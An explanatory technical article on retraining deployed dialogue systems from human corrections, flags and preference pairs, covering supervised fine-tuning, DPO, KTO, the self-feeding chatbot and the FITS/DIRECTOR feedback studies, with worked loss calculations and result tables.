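# Retraining deployed dialogue systems on human corrections and alternative replies

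## How a corrected reply becomes training data

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a customer-support chatbot or a general assistant like ChatGPT. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train the model before release, but users keep finding mistakes afterward. Many react in ways that a company can record, such as rewriting a reply, pressing thumbs-down, asking for another attempt, or picking the better of two versions. Retraining turns these events into examples and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, so that later conversations go better.

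The idea is older than today's chatbots. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) let a small question-answering bot answer a batch of questions, collected a teacher's feedback, updated the bot and repeated the cycle. Some teachers were simulated and others were paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The bot improved over the rounds. Models have since become much larger, and researchers have found more ways to use a single piece of feedback.

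### One booking, several records

A customer asks a travel company's chat system to move a booking from Friday to Sunday. The system replies, "You cannot move this booking to Sunday," which is wrong because the fare allows changes. A human support worker watching the chat replaces the reply with "You can move this booking to Sunday at no charge."

The *context* is the conversation up to the point where the system must reply. The worker's sentence is a *correction*, a reply that a person writes or edits to replace one the system gave or proposed. The company can store the event in several forms.

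| Record | Contents | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Target reply | Context and correction | Supervised fine-tuning: make the correction more likely |
| Flagged reply | Context, original reply, the mark "bad" | Train a good/bad classifier, or use KTO |
| Preference pair | Context, correction (chosen), original reply (rejected) | Train a reward model, or use DPO |

Other events yield less training data than a correction does. A thumbs-down alone is a *flag*, which marks a reply as good or bad without supplying a replacement, so it fills only the middle row. A user who picks one of two versions supplies a preference pair, though both replies may be poor. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) also uses corrections to calculate an edit cost, which measures how much of the reply the person had to change. A system can learn to predict that cost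 and then to write replies that keep it low.

### A loss for each record

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on a record. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

For the target reply, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correction, added up token by token:

loss = −[log p(You | context) + log p(can | context, You) + log p(move | context, You can) + …]

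If the model gives "can" a probability of 0.05 after "You", that token adds 3.0 to the loss, using natural logarithms. Once training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.5. Tokens whose probability is already close to one add almost nothing. This method, called *supervised fine-tuning*, does not use the rejected reply. "Cannot" becomes less likely only because the probabilities at each position must sum to one.

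Adding up the loss over tokens gives little weight to the changed words when a correction keeps most of the original wording. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce a human-edited reply from the original reply and comments on it. In a substantial share of cases, the trained model copied the original. They suspect this happened because human edits preserve most of the early tokens, so copying scores well on most of the text. A support system given only the context has no original to copy, but the one word that mattered is still a small part of the total loss.

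Developers usually use flagged replies to train a classifier that outputs p, the probability that a reply is good. Its loss is −log p if the reply was flagged as good and −log(1 − p) if it was flagged as bad. A classifier that gives the wrong booking reply a 0.8 chance of being good incurs a loss of 1.6, and one that gives it a 0.1 chance incurs a loss of 0.1. Developers use the classifier to remove bad training examples, rank candidate replies, or supply the score in reinforcement learning. DIRECTOR builds it into the dialogue model to guide the choice of each token.

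The preference pair calls for a comparison. A *reward model* gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability that people prefer the correction:

P(correction preferred) = exp(r_correction) / [exp(r_correction) + exp(r_original)] = σ(r_correction − r_original)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative log of this probability. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same result, since only the difference matters. In the classic method, reinforcement learning then trains the dialogue model to produce replies that score highly. A penalty, weighted by a number β (beta), discourages the model from drifting away from the reference model, a frozen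 copy of it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is a known result about that penalised objective. The best possible model takes each reply's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Turn this around and the reward can be read off the model:

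r = β · log(probability under the model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the context

Both replies in a pair share a context, so when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other the last term vanishes. That is fortunate, because computing it would require a sum over every possible reply. What remains is the loss for *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO:

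loss = −log σ(β · [Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected])

Each Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability relative to the reference model. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller departure from the reference. (ORPO, a related method, dispenses with the reference model.)

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO trains the model directly against the words that were wrong. How much this helps with small corrections is not yet settled. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains only on the few words an editor substituted at the point of failure. It describes a DPO version as a natural alternative but leaves a systematic comparison of the two to future work.

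### DPO with numbers

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-probability changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the correction by 2 and lowers that of the original reply by 1, the difference is 3. With β = 0.1, this is scaled to 0.3, and the loss falls to 0.554. Changes of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, because the difference is still 3.

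| Change for the correction | Change for the original reply | Loss | The correction is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | as likely as before |
| +2 | −1 | 0.554 | 7.4 times as likely |
| −1 | −4 | 0.554 | 0.37 times as likely |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the last row the model has become less likely to give the reply the support worker wrote. An engineer who watches only the training loss will not notice this change.

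Training also keeps pushing the two replies apart until the gap is large. With β = 0.1, the gap between the two changes in log-probability must reach about 22.5 to bring the loss on this pair down to 0.1, which is a lot for two sentences that differ in a handful of words.

### Why the correction can lose probability

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give the clearest account of the mechanism. Every reply has a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make that reply more likely. A DPO step moves along the correction's gradient and against the original reply's. If the two gradients point in similar directions, pushing the original down also drags the correction down. For a small step, and up to a common factor,

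- the correction's log-probability changes by the squared length of its own gradient, minus the overlap (the inner product) of the two gradients;
- the original reply's log-probability changes by the overlap, minus the squared length of its own gradient.

With squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5, the changes are −1 and −4, as shown in the last row of the table. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected reply often had the longer gradient in practice, which is the condition for both replies to become less likely. They also showed, in simplified settings, that the overlap grows as the two replies share more tokens.

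Corrections tend to produce such pairs. In the booking example, both replies begin with "You" in the same context, so that token cancels out of the loss completely. Both also contain "move this booking to Sunday", after "can" in one and "cannot" in the other, and the model probably finds the phrase about equally predictable either way. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version, in which the outputs are structured records extracted from text. The right and wrong records differ in a few tokens and share all the brackets and field names. Their analysis shows that DPO can spread its updates over the shared tokens, and can widen the overall gap between the two outputs while the rare tokens that make the preferred one correct lose probability.

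When a reply loses probability in training, other replies gain it. The probability may go to a harmless paraphrase ("Yes, Sunday is fine"), but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can also go to a reply with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

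In a more realistic experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and the training data marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the unsafe requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to make it refuse.

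Pal and colleagues had earlier blamed the damage on pairs with a small edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. In tests by Razin and colleagues, edit distance predicted little, but a measure of how similarly the model represents the two replies internally ranked the damage correctly. Two replies with quite different wording can therefore be too similar for DPO. The results are probably less informative about one-word corrections, because the main datasets contain separately generated answers rather than light edits of one answer.

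Several remedies are in use:

- **Add a supervised term.** The loss then also rewards making the chosen reply likely in its own right. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), with such a term in place, the implied reward of chosen replies stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while that of rejected replies fell to −14.2. The correction held its ground, in other words, but hardly gained any.
- **Protect the tokens that matter.** Fodeh and colleagues add the supervised push only on preferred tokens about which the model is unsure. On a benchmark of scientific text this improved their measures of labels and links by 11.59% relative to supervised fine-tuning. Nobody in that study tested it on conversation.
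- **Ignore shared or uninformative tokens.** Yuan and colleagues proposed learning a sparse mask over tokens, and *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a fixed one that takes very common tokens out of the score.
- **Drop the most similar pairs.** Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs that their measure rated least similar. Adding a supervised term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate further.

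Filtering suits a company with millions of pairs better than one with a few thousand corrections. It would also discard the booking pair, which shows the system the difference between "can" and "cannot". When the edits are small, adding a supervised term looks like the more natural first step.

This problem still appears in work after 2024. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected replies falling under plain DPO in a small model, and proposes another fix.

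### Learning from flags without pairs

Most users never write a correction, and a thumbs-down comes with no better reply to set beside it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for this case. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO gives each flagged reply a value:

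value of a good reply = λ_good · σ(β · [Δ − z])

value of a bad reply = λ_bad · σ(β · [z − Δ])

Again, Δ is the change in the reply's log-probability against the reference model. The loss is λ minus the value. The reference point z measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. To estimate z with little compute, the method pairs each context with a reply from another context in the same batch and measures how much more likely these mismatched replies have become. If the model makes a good reply more likely only by making all replies more likely, z rises too and the value does not change.

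With β = 0.1, z = 0 and both weights at 1, lowering the log-probability of the bad booking reply by 1 cuts its loss from 0.5 to 0.475, without using a correction. The weights λ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad flags. For a support desk with 100 good flags and 1,000 bad ones, the recommended setting weights each good flag 10 to 15 times as heavily as a bad one.

KTO did well in the original experiments, even though it learns from less information than DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples when training Llama-7B with KTO, and it still beat DPO. In another test they trained Mistral-7B on only one reply per context, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's own 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so this result is closer to a tie than a win for KTO.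 The models date from 2023, and the flags came from splitting up research datasets, not from a live product. Even so, the researchers' advice to use KTO when feedback arrives as flags, and DPO when it arrives as fairly clean and consistent pairs, is sensible. KTO learns almost nothing from examples that are far from the current model's behaviour, which protects it from mistaken flags but can also prevent it from learning from hard examples.

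Training on flags is more closely related to training on pairs than it looks. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that if DPO's implied reward is treated as the output of a good/bad classifier, the classifier's loss is always at least as large as the DPO loss. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore limits how large the DPO loss can be. The classifier's loss also differs between the two cases that DPO cannot distinguish. For the booking pair, changes of +2 and −1 give a combined classifier loss of 1.243, and changes of −1 and −4 give 1.257, so the loss is correctly lower in the first case, though only slightly.

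### What a correction establishes

A correction is evidence that one person judged one reply better than another in one context. The worker who fixed the booking reply was in a hurry, and a better answer might have mentioned that Sunday's departure leaves two hours earlier. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to imitate the worker's sentence, while a preference pair records only that the worker preferred it to the original.

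Misra and colleagues tested how much it matters that users edit thoroughly. They had a language model play a user with fixed tastes in summaries and emails, and edit in two styles. A strong editor fixed everything it disliked, and a weak one fixed only some of it each time. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on thousands of edits and measured how much a strong editor still had to change, as a fraction of the reply's length.

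| Summaries: remaining edits | Trained on strong edits | Trained on weak edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Supervised fine-tuning did well when the edits were thorough but gained almost nothing when they were partial, as expected when a model imitates half-finished work. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on partial edits, but worse than no training on thorough ones. The DPO results call for some caution because the models tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the experimenters had to trim the output. On emails, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning with both kinds of editor, and the combined loss did worse than DPO. The table shows that the best use of a correction depends on how thorough it is, but it doesn't rank the methods overall.

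Treating an edit as a preference raises a subtler problem, because the model wrote one reply and a human wrote the other. In the standard recipe, the model writes both replies and a person compares them, so the replies are *on-policy data*, meaning that the current version of the model produced them. Misra and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry still applies to corrections if the probability that people edit reply A into reply B, divided by the probability that they edit B into A, equals the ratio of B's probability to A's under the ideal model. Tired support workers who have a standard phrase to paste in may not edit this way.

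A corrected reply is not always better than the original. Early in the HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues found that editors often changed what they personally disliked instead of what the reviewers' comments had asked for. These edits also tended to shorten replies, probably because deleting is easier than writing. The "bad" flag that a correction gives the original reply can also mislead, because a worker may replace an accurate reply that sounds cold.

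The absence of a correction is even weaker evidence. If nobody corrects the system's next reply in the booking chat, the reply may have been good, or the worker may have been busy with another customer. Li and colleagues built this ambiguity into one of their simulated tasks, where the teacher rewarded a right answer only half the time, so a reward of zero could mean a wrong answer or just missing feedback. The ambiguity is far worse at the scale of a consumer product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot could attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, and the researchers labelled the rest 0. The classifier predicted well which new models would attract more hearts, but it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which rarely get hearts.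 A label of 0 in this data means only that nobody added a heart, so a developer who treats it as a sign of a bad reply will train the system on a mistake.

### Two kinds of human effort

Developers often say they want to reduce human involvement. They may mean less labelling (producing training data) or less intervention (stepping into live conversations when the system fails).

Labelling can be a large operation. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people commented on each reply, and separate groups then rewrote some of the replies, leaving 14,461 original replies with edits after cleaning. Corrections made during ordinary work avoid much of this cost. As Misra and colleagues point out, people who edit a draft for their own use don't need to be paid and have a reason to get it right. Having a model guess the missing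 labels or learning more from each flag can also reduce costs.

Support workers still have to correct the system once it is running, and intervention is measured by how often and how heavily they do so. In robotics, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections by 120 people who had stopped a robot and redirected it. They too treated each correction as better than what it replaced, but not as ideal. They also used its timing, assuming that the robot's behaviour had seemed increasingly bad to the person until they intervened. Comparing the corrected movement with the planned one helped most in working out what the person wanted, and timing was a strong guide to when people would step in. A support company could also log when workers take over, since a worker who does so at the fourth reply may have started to worry at the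 second.

The effort of labelling and the effort of stepping into conversations can change independently. A company that replaces its annotators with an automatic labeller spends less on labelling, but its support workers will step in as often as before unless the retrained system makes fewer mistakes. If it does, the company also gets fewer free corrections, and those it still gets come from the conversations that are hardest for the system.

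## The self-feeding chatbot: asking users what it should have said

The support worker in the booking example corrects the system as part of the job. Someone chatting with a bot for fun doesn't have to, and will usually respond to a nonsensical reply by complaining, changing the subject or leaving. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) had the bot respond to complaints by asking the user what it should have said. They called their system the self-feeding chatbot because it collected new training examples from its own conversations.

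Researchers at Facebook and Stanford first trained a small-talk bot to choose its next reply using PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations in which pairs of paid crowdworkers got to know each other. They also trained a *satisfaction classifier*, which predicts whether the user was content with a reply, based mainly on the user's next message, called the *follow-up message*.

### What happened at each turn

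1. The user sends a message. The classifier reads it together with the bot's previous reply and outputs a score between 0 (dissatisfied) and 1 (satisfied).
2. If the score is above 0.5, the software stores the user's message as a reply to imitate, with the conversation before it as the context. The chat goes on as normal.
3. If the score is below 0.5, the bot apologises and asks, "What should I have said instead?" The software stores the answer with the context as it stood just before the bad reply. The bot then thanks the user, clears its history and asks for a new topic.
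4. Every so often, the researchers retrain the bot on the original data and everything it has stored.

In one chat, the bot said it mostly listened to jazz, and the user answered, "jazz is a fun genre. i play the trombone". A message like that becomes an imitation example, in this case of a sensible reply to someone who likes jazz. In another chat, a user asked about the bot's favourite drink, and the bot replied that it loved animals and worked at the zoo. The user wrote, "Wrong answer," and, when asked for a better reply, suggested, "you should have said my favorite drink is either juice, coke or wine".

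Imitating users makes sense in small talk because both sides are doing the same thing. It would make much less sense for the travel company, whose system would learn to make customers' requests, such as moving a booking to Sunday, rather than respond to them. Hancock and colleagues acknowledged that the imitation examples might not be useful when the bot and the human have different roles, but expected that the requested corrections still would be.

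### A bot that picked its replies from a list

The self-feeding chatbot chose its replies from a list of 127,712 that people had written in PersonaChat, rather than generating text. At each turn it scored every reply on the list against the context, which was only the bot's last message and the user's answer to it, and sent the one with the highest score. A small neural network turned the context into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turned each candidate reply into a vector of the same length. The score was the dot product of the two vectors.

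In training, the model had to pick out the true reply from a batch of 128, where the other 127 belonged to other conversations:

loss = −log [exp(s_true) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_128))]

Each s is a score. A model that scores all 128 replies equally has a loss of 4.85, and the loss approaches zero as the true reply's score rises above the others. This is the supervised loss from the booking example, with whole replies in place of tokens. A correction therefore changed the bot's scores without giving it any new sentences to say, so the bot could choose better from the same list the next time a similar context came up.

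The researchers put a special token in front of each correction and trained the same networks to predict it, as a separate task from choosing an ordinary reply. The idea came from earlier work on *forward prediction*, in which a model learns by predicting what its teacher will say and needs no numerical reward. Li and colleagues had used it with their question-answering bot. A teacher might respond to a wrong answer with "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton", and a model can only predict that sentence if it has some information about who was in the film.

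Forward prediction suited the users' answers, because many of them would have made odd replies. In a random sample of 200, Hancock and colleagues found that 53% could serve as replies unchanged ("my favorite food is pizza"). Another 24.5% contained a usable reply inside a phrase like "you could have said", 14.5% were instructions ("answer the question about having children!"), and 8% offered several options. The researchers used all the answers unedited. A developer who used supervised fine-tuning to train a modern text-generating model on the same answers would risk teaching it to say "you could have said" to customers, and would probably need to extract or rewrite the replies first.

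### How much the examples were worth

The researchers gathered 60,000 imitation examples and 60,000 corrections, and added them to different amounts of ordinary PersonaChat data. The test was to find the reply a person had really given among 20 candidates, 19 of them drawn at random, so guessing would score 5%. These are the accuracies, in percent, averaged over 20 training runs:

| Added data | 20,000 supervised examples | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
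|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 imitation examples | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 20,000 corrections | 35.0 | 38.9 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| 60,000 corrections | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| 60,000 of each | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

With the least supervised data, the two kinds of example together raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With the most, they raised it from 44.7% to 46.3%, a statistically significant but modest gain. The 39.7% is close to the 39.1% in the top row, so all 120,000 examples from deployment helped about as much as 40,000 more turns of conversation between two humans would have. That is good value if users supply the examples for free, but not if a company has to pay for them.

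Training on about 20,000 corrections helped as much as training on 60,000 imitation examples. The bot collected roughly one correction for every two imitation examples, so corrections also contributed more per hour of conversation. However, they required some effort from the user, unlike imitation examples.

Hancock and colleagues attribute the difference to where the examples come from. Users give corrections when the bot has just failed, whereas imitation examples come from conversations that were already going well. If so, corrections of the bot's current version should help more than corrections of an old one, and the researchers tested this. A model trained on 40,000 corrections of a single version reached 36.7% accuracy. Retraining the bot after the first 20,000 and collecting the rest from the retrained version raised this to 37.1%, a small gain but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.027).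 Splitting the imitation examples in the same way made no difference, which fits the explanation.

In the main experiment, users corrected only a bot trained on 20,000 supervised examples. The models in the right-hand column of the table, which had 131,000, therefore learned from corrections of a weaker bot's mistakes. Corrections of their own mistakes might have helped them more.

The 20-candidate test is much easier than the bot's real task of choosing from 127,712 replies. With 10,000 candidates, the added data raised accuracy from 0.8% to 2.0% for the bot with the least original training data, and from 2.5% to 2.8% for the bot with the most. These low scores are hard to interpret because dozens of the 10,000 replies might have been good answers, but only one counted as correct. Neither test measures whether people enjoyed talking to the retrained bot more, which is what a company would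 want to know.

### Deciding when to ask

A bot that asks for corrections too often annoys users, and one that asks too rarely misses corrections and stores complaints as replies to imitate. Hancock and colleagues compared several ways of detecting a bad reply. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, recall is the share of bad replies detected, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

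Crowdworkers rated each of the bot's replies from 1 to 5 to provide training data for the classifier. A rating of 1 counted as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied. The researchers discarded the 2s to separate the classes more cleanly, so live conversations probably contain more borderline cases than these results reflect.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot has low confidence in its top reply | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
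| Bot's top two replies score almost the same | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Six hand-written patterns for common complaints | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 ratings | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on 40,000 ratings | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The uncertainty methods did even worse than an F1 of 0.56 suggests. They reached their best scores by catching almost every bad reply at a precision below 0.4, so they probably flagged nearly everything. When at least half of the detections had to be right, recall fell to 0.04.

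A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to its mistakes here for two reasons. First, a model that is bad at choosing replies also tends to be bad at detecting its poor choices. The second reason applies only to open conversation, where very different replies can be equally good. Asked about seafood, a person might say that they love it or that fish is disgusting. A good model should score both replies highly, so its confidence in either one will be low even though neither is a mistake. Uncertainty would presumably be a better guide in the booking chat, where the fare either allows the change or doesn't.

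The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the uncertainty methods, because they had to flag bad replies before the user reacted. The classifier used the user's follow-up message, and "what are you talking about?" is an obvious sign of a bad reply. But the user has already seen the bad reply by then, and a reliable measure of uncertainty could have prevented some of those replies.

The classifier still missed some complaints. In one of the published chats, a user asked the bot how old its children were and got an answer about air conditioning. The user wrote, "that has nothing to do with what i said," and the bot replied with a remark about straightening its hair. Under the rules above, the complaint would have gone into the imitation data as an example of a good reply. When the researchers deliberately left dissatisfied messages in that data, accuracy fell by 1.2 points with 20,000 supervised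 examples and by 0.6 with 131,000. Forty times as many ratings made the classifier more precise but left recall at 0.84, so about one bad reply in six still got through. Later projects such as FITS trained their own satisfaction classifiers.

### Why the bot's own replies made poor examples

Hancock and colleagues also tried training the bot on its own replies when the classifier judged that the user was happy, but this made the bot worse.

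| Added data | 20,000 supervised examples | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| About 33,000 of the bot's replies, unfiltered | 19.3 | 39.0 |
| About 32,000 of the bot's replies with high predicted satisfaction | 22.7 | 40.4 |

Filtering by predicted satisfaction recovered only a small part of the loss. The researchers also trained a classifier to find excellent replies, using ratings of 5 as the positive class and 1 to 3 as the negative. After training on more than 34,000 examples, its precision was at most 0.70, even when it only had to find a tenth of the excellent replies.

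Bad replies are easy to spot because people mostly react to them in a few standard ways, such as expressing confusion or asking for clarification. After a good reply, the conversation continues, so a classifier can't recognise one without modelling what would be appropriate to say next, which is the same problem the bot has to solve. Training on the bot's good replies also adds little, because the bot had already ranked them first, and training on a mistake makes it harder to correct.

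A system can sometimes learn from its own replies. Li and colleagues had some success with reward-based imitation, in which the bot trained only on those of its own answers that a teacher had marked as right. The bot also occasionally gave a random answer, in case it found a right one that it would not otherwise have chosen. But the questions were about films and had right answers, which the teacher knew, whereas the self-feeding chatbot had to infer approval from the tone of the user's next message. Reinforcement learning with a reward model also trains on the system's own replies, and it too depends on how good the scores are.

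### Real users and current products

The self-feeding chatbot's users were crowdworkers, whom Hancock and colleagues told to talk as they would to someone they had just met. Some workers gave poor answers, misunderstood the instructions or treated the bot as a search engine. The researchers left the conversations unfiltered, reasoning that a real deployment would be just as messy.

In some ways a real deployment would be harder. The first 40,000 corrections came from 17,250 conversations of ten turns each, so the bot asked what it should have said more than twice per conversation on average, and changed the subject each time. Paid crowdworkers will put up with these interruptions, but members of the public could leave. Crowdworkers also have little reason to mislead a bot deliberately, whereas BlenderBot 3, a later public chatbot, had to be designed for people who would.

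The *Self-feeding Chatbot* project was archived in March 2021, according to its page on the site of ParlAI, the dialogue-research software that hosted its code. The big consumer products mostly collect flags and choices between two replies, rather than asking users what the chatbot should have said. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs buttons, while 29% had ever written a comment. Both figures are probably high for users in general, because many respondents came from a pool screened for having given feedback. By May 2024, ChatGPT had replaced the empty text box shown after a thumbs-down with a menu of preset complaints.

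Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its site for developers, covers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments and votes between two responses, but not requests for a corrected reply. In the Gemini app, users can mark a response as good or bad and optionally add a reason, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, interrupts users with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" but records only a rating, and Anthropic's *Data usage* page rules out using the responses for training.

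Few people write a better reply, even when a text box lets them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 people to find out why. Several of the less experienced users had not realised they could give feedback, and one said of ChatGPT, "It never asked me to".

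Sharma and colleagues then built a prototype that asks users questions, though it doesn't ask them to write the finished reply. When a user has only a vague complaint, such as that something doesn't sound right, the prototype can open a panel and ask short questions until the complaint becomes an instruction the model can follow. In a trial with 20 people on writing tasks, users gave more frequent and more detailed feedback with this and several other aids than with ordinary ChatGPT. The prototype used the feedback to improve the document at hand, not to retrain the model.

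## FITS and JUICER: comparing kinds of feedback and filling in missing corrections

The self-feeding chatbot asked its users only for a better reply. Users who won't write one may still press thumbs-down, say what was wrong, or point out that the bot looked up the wrong thing. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected all these kinds of feedback in the same conversations to find out how useful each was. They called the dataset FITS, for Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) then used FITS to build JUICER, a procedure that fills in corrections users never wrote. Most of the researchers on both projects worked at Meta (formerly Facebook).

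### Finding where a reply went wrong

The two main bots in FITS, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each have about 2.7 billion parameters (weights) and can search the internet. They write a search query, read the results and then reply. SeeKeR also writes out the relevant piece of knowledge before it replies.

In one example, a user asks what is happening in F1 these days. The bot searches for "F1 metric" and replies that F1 is a metric used for classification. The metric is real, and Hancock and colleagues scored their classifiers with it, but the user meant motor racing. A crowdworker could respond to a reply like this with:

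- a flag, good or bad;
- a comment on what went wrong, such as "Search was the wrong type of F1, not racing!";
- a component correction, which fixes one step of the bot's work (here, the query "Formula 1 news", or in other cases the passage in the search results that the bot should have used);
- a corrected reply, if the problem lay elsewhere.

Workers flagged every reply and commented on every bad one. They then chose the main cause of the failure, which determined whether they corrected the query, the passage or the reply. Each bad reply therefore received only one kind of correction.

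Each correction was used in the conversation immediately. If a worker supplied a query, the bot had to use it on its next turn. If the worker selected a passage, it became part of the bot's input. A corrected reply appeared in the chat as though the bot had written it. In the booking example, the customer would see "You can move this booking to Sunday at no charge" under the system's name and could then ask about seats. Xu and colleagues point out that without this step, a poor bot could get stuck early and the worker would have to abandon the chat, leaving no feedback on the later stages of a task.

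The drawback is that the later contexts in FITS are better than the bots would have reached alone. Other crowdworkers judged that 90.4% of the conversations completed their task, which partly reflects how much the first workers helped.

A group of 152 people proposed the 1,108 tasks, which include finding small hypoallergenic dogs and choosing gravel for a driveway. Xu and colleagues recruited more than 700 crowdworkers over about six months, and the dataset has over 14,000 dialogues and 210,000 messages.

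### How DIRECTOR uses flags

Flags are the easiest kind of feedback to give, but a bot can't learn from a bad reply through plain supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of using flags. In two of them, the bot writes several candidate replies and a satisfaction classifier scores them. Reranking sends the highest-scoring reply, while reward-based learning fine-tunes the bot to produce it. Both methods depend on the bot having written at least one good candidate.

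The third method, from *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), was designed to avoid this limit. It builds the classifier into the dialogue model, where it can influence each token as the model generates it.

A DIRECTOR model has two outputs, called heads, on top of one shared network. At each position, the first head gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, as in any language model. The second head gives every token a separate score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that the token belongs in a good reply. Training adds up two losses:

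loss = next-token loss + γ · classifier loss

Good replies train both heads, while bad ones train only the classifier. When the model writes, it combines the two outputs:

probability of a token = P(next) · P(good)^γ / Z

Here Z rescales the results so they sum to one, and γ (gamma) sets the classifier's weight. Developers can choose a different γ when generating text than in training. With γ = 0, the model behaves like an ordinary language model.

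Suppose the booking system has generated "You" and there are three candidates for the next token. The first head gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6, "can" 0.3 and "may" 0.1. The second head, trained on flags, scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

| γ | "cannot" | "can" | "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

With γ = 1, the product is 0.12 for "cannot" and 0.27 for "can", so "can" now ranks above "cannot". Reranking could have made this change only if a finished candidate had contained "can".

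The second head adds little computation, since it scores the whole vocabulary at once. In a test on abusive messages, DIRECTOR took 0.32 seconds per example, compared with 0.23 for the plain model and 1.99 for FUDGE, an earlier method with a separate classifier. People who read 150 replies from each model judged 107 of DIRECTOR's safe, compared with 54 of the plain model's. But Arora and colleagues also found that the first head sometimes became slightly worse at predicting text, presumably because it shared the network with the classifier.

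The labels are also crude. If a user flags the booking reply as bad, every token in it is labeled bad, including "You" and "Sunday". This resembles the shared-token problem in DPO. Shi and colleagues later tried a version, DIRECTOR OVERLAP, that relabels a bad reply's token as good if it also appears in the correction. In FITS, 28.4% of the tokens in bad replies also appear in the corrections.

### Which feedback helped most

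Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained bots and flagged their replies. The table gives the percentage of replies they marked as good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Flags, by reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Flags, by reward-based learning | 36.4 | – |
| Comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Flags, through DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
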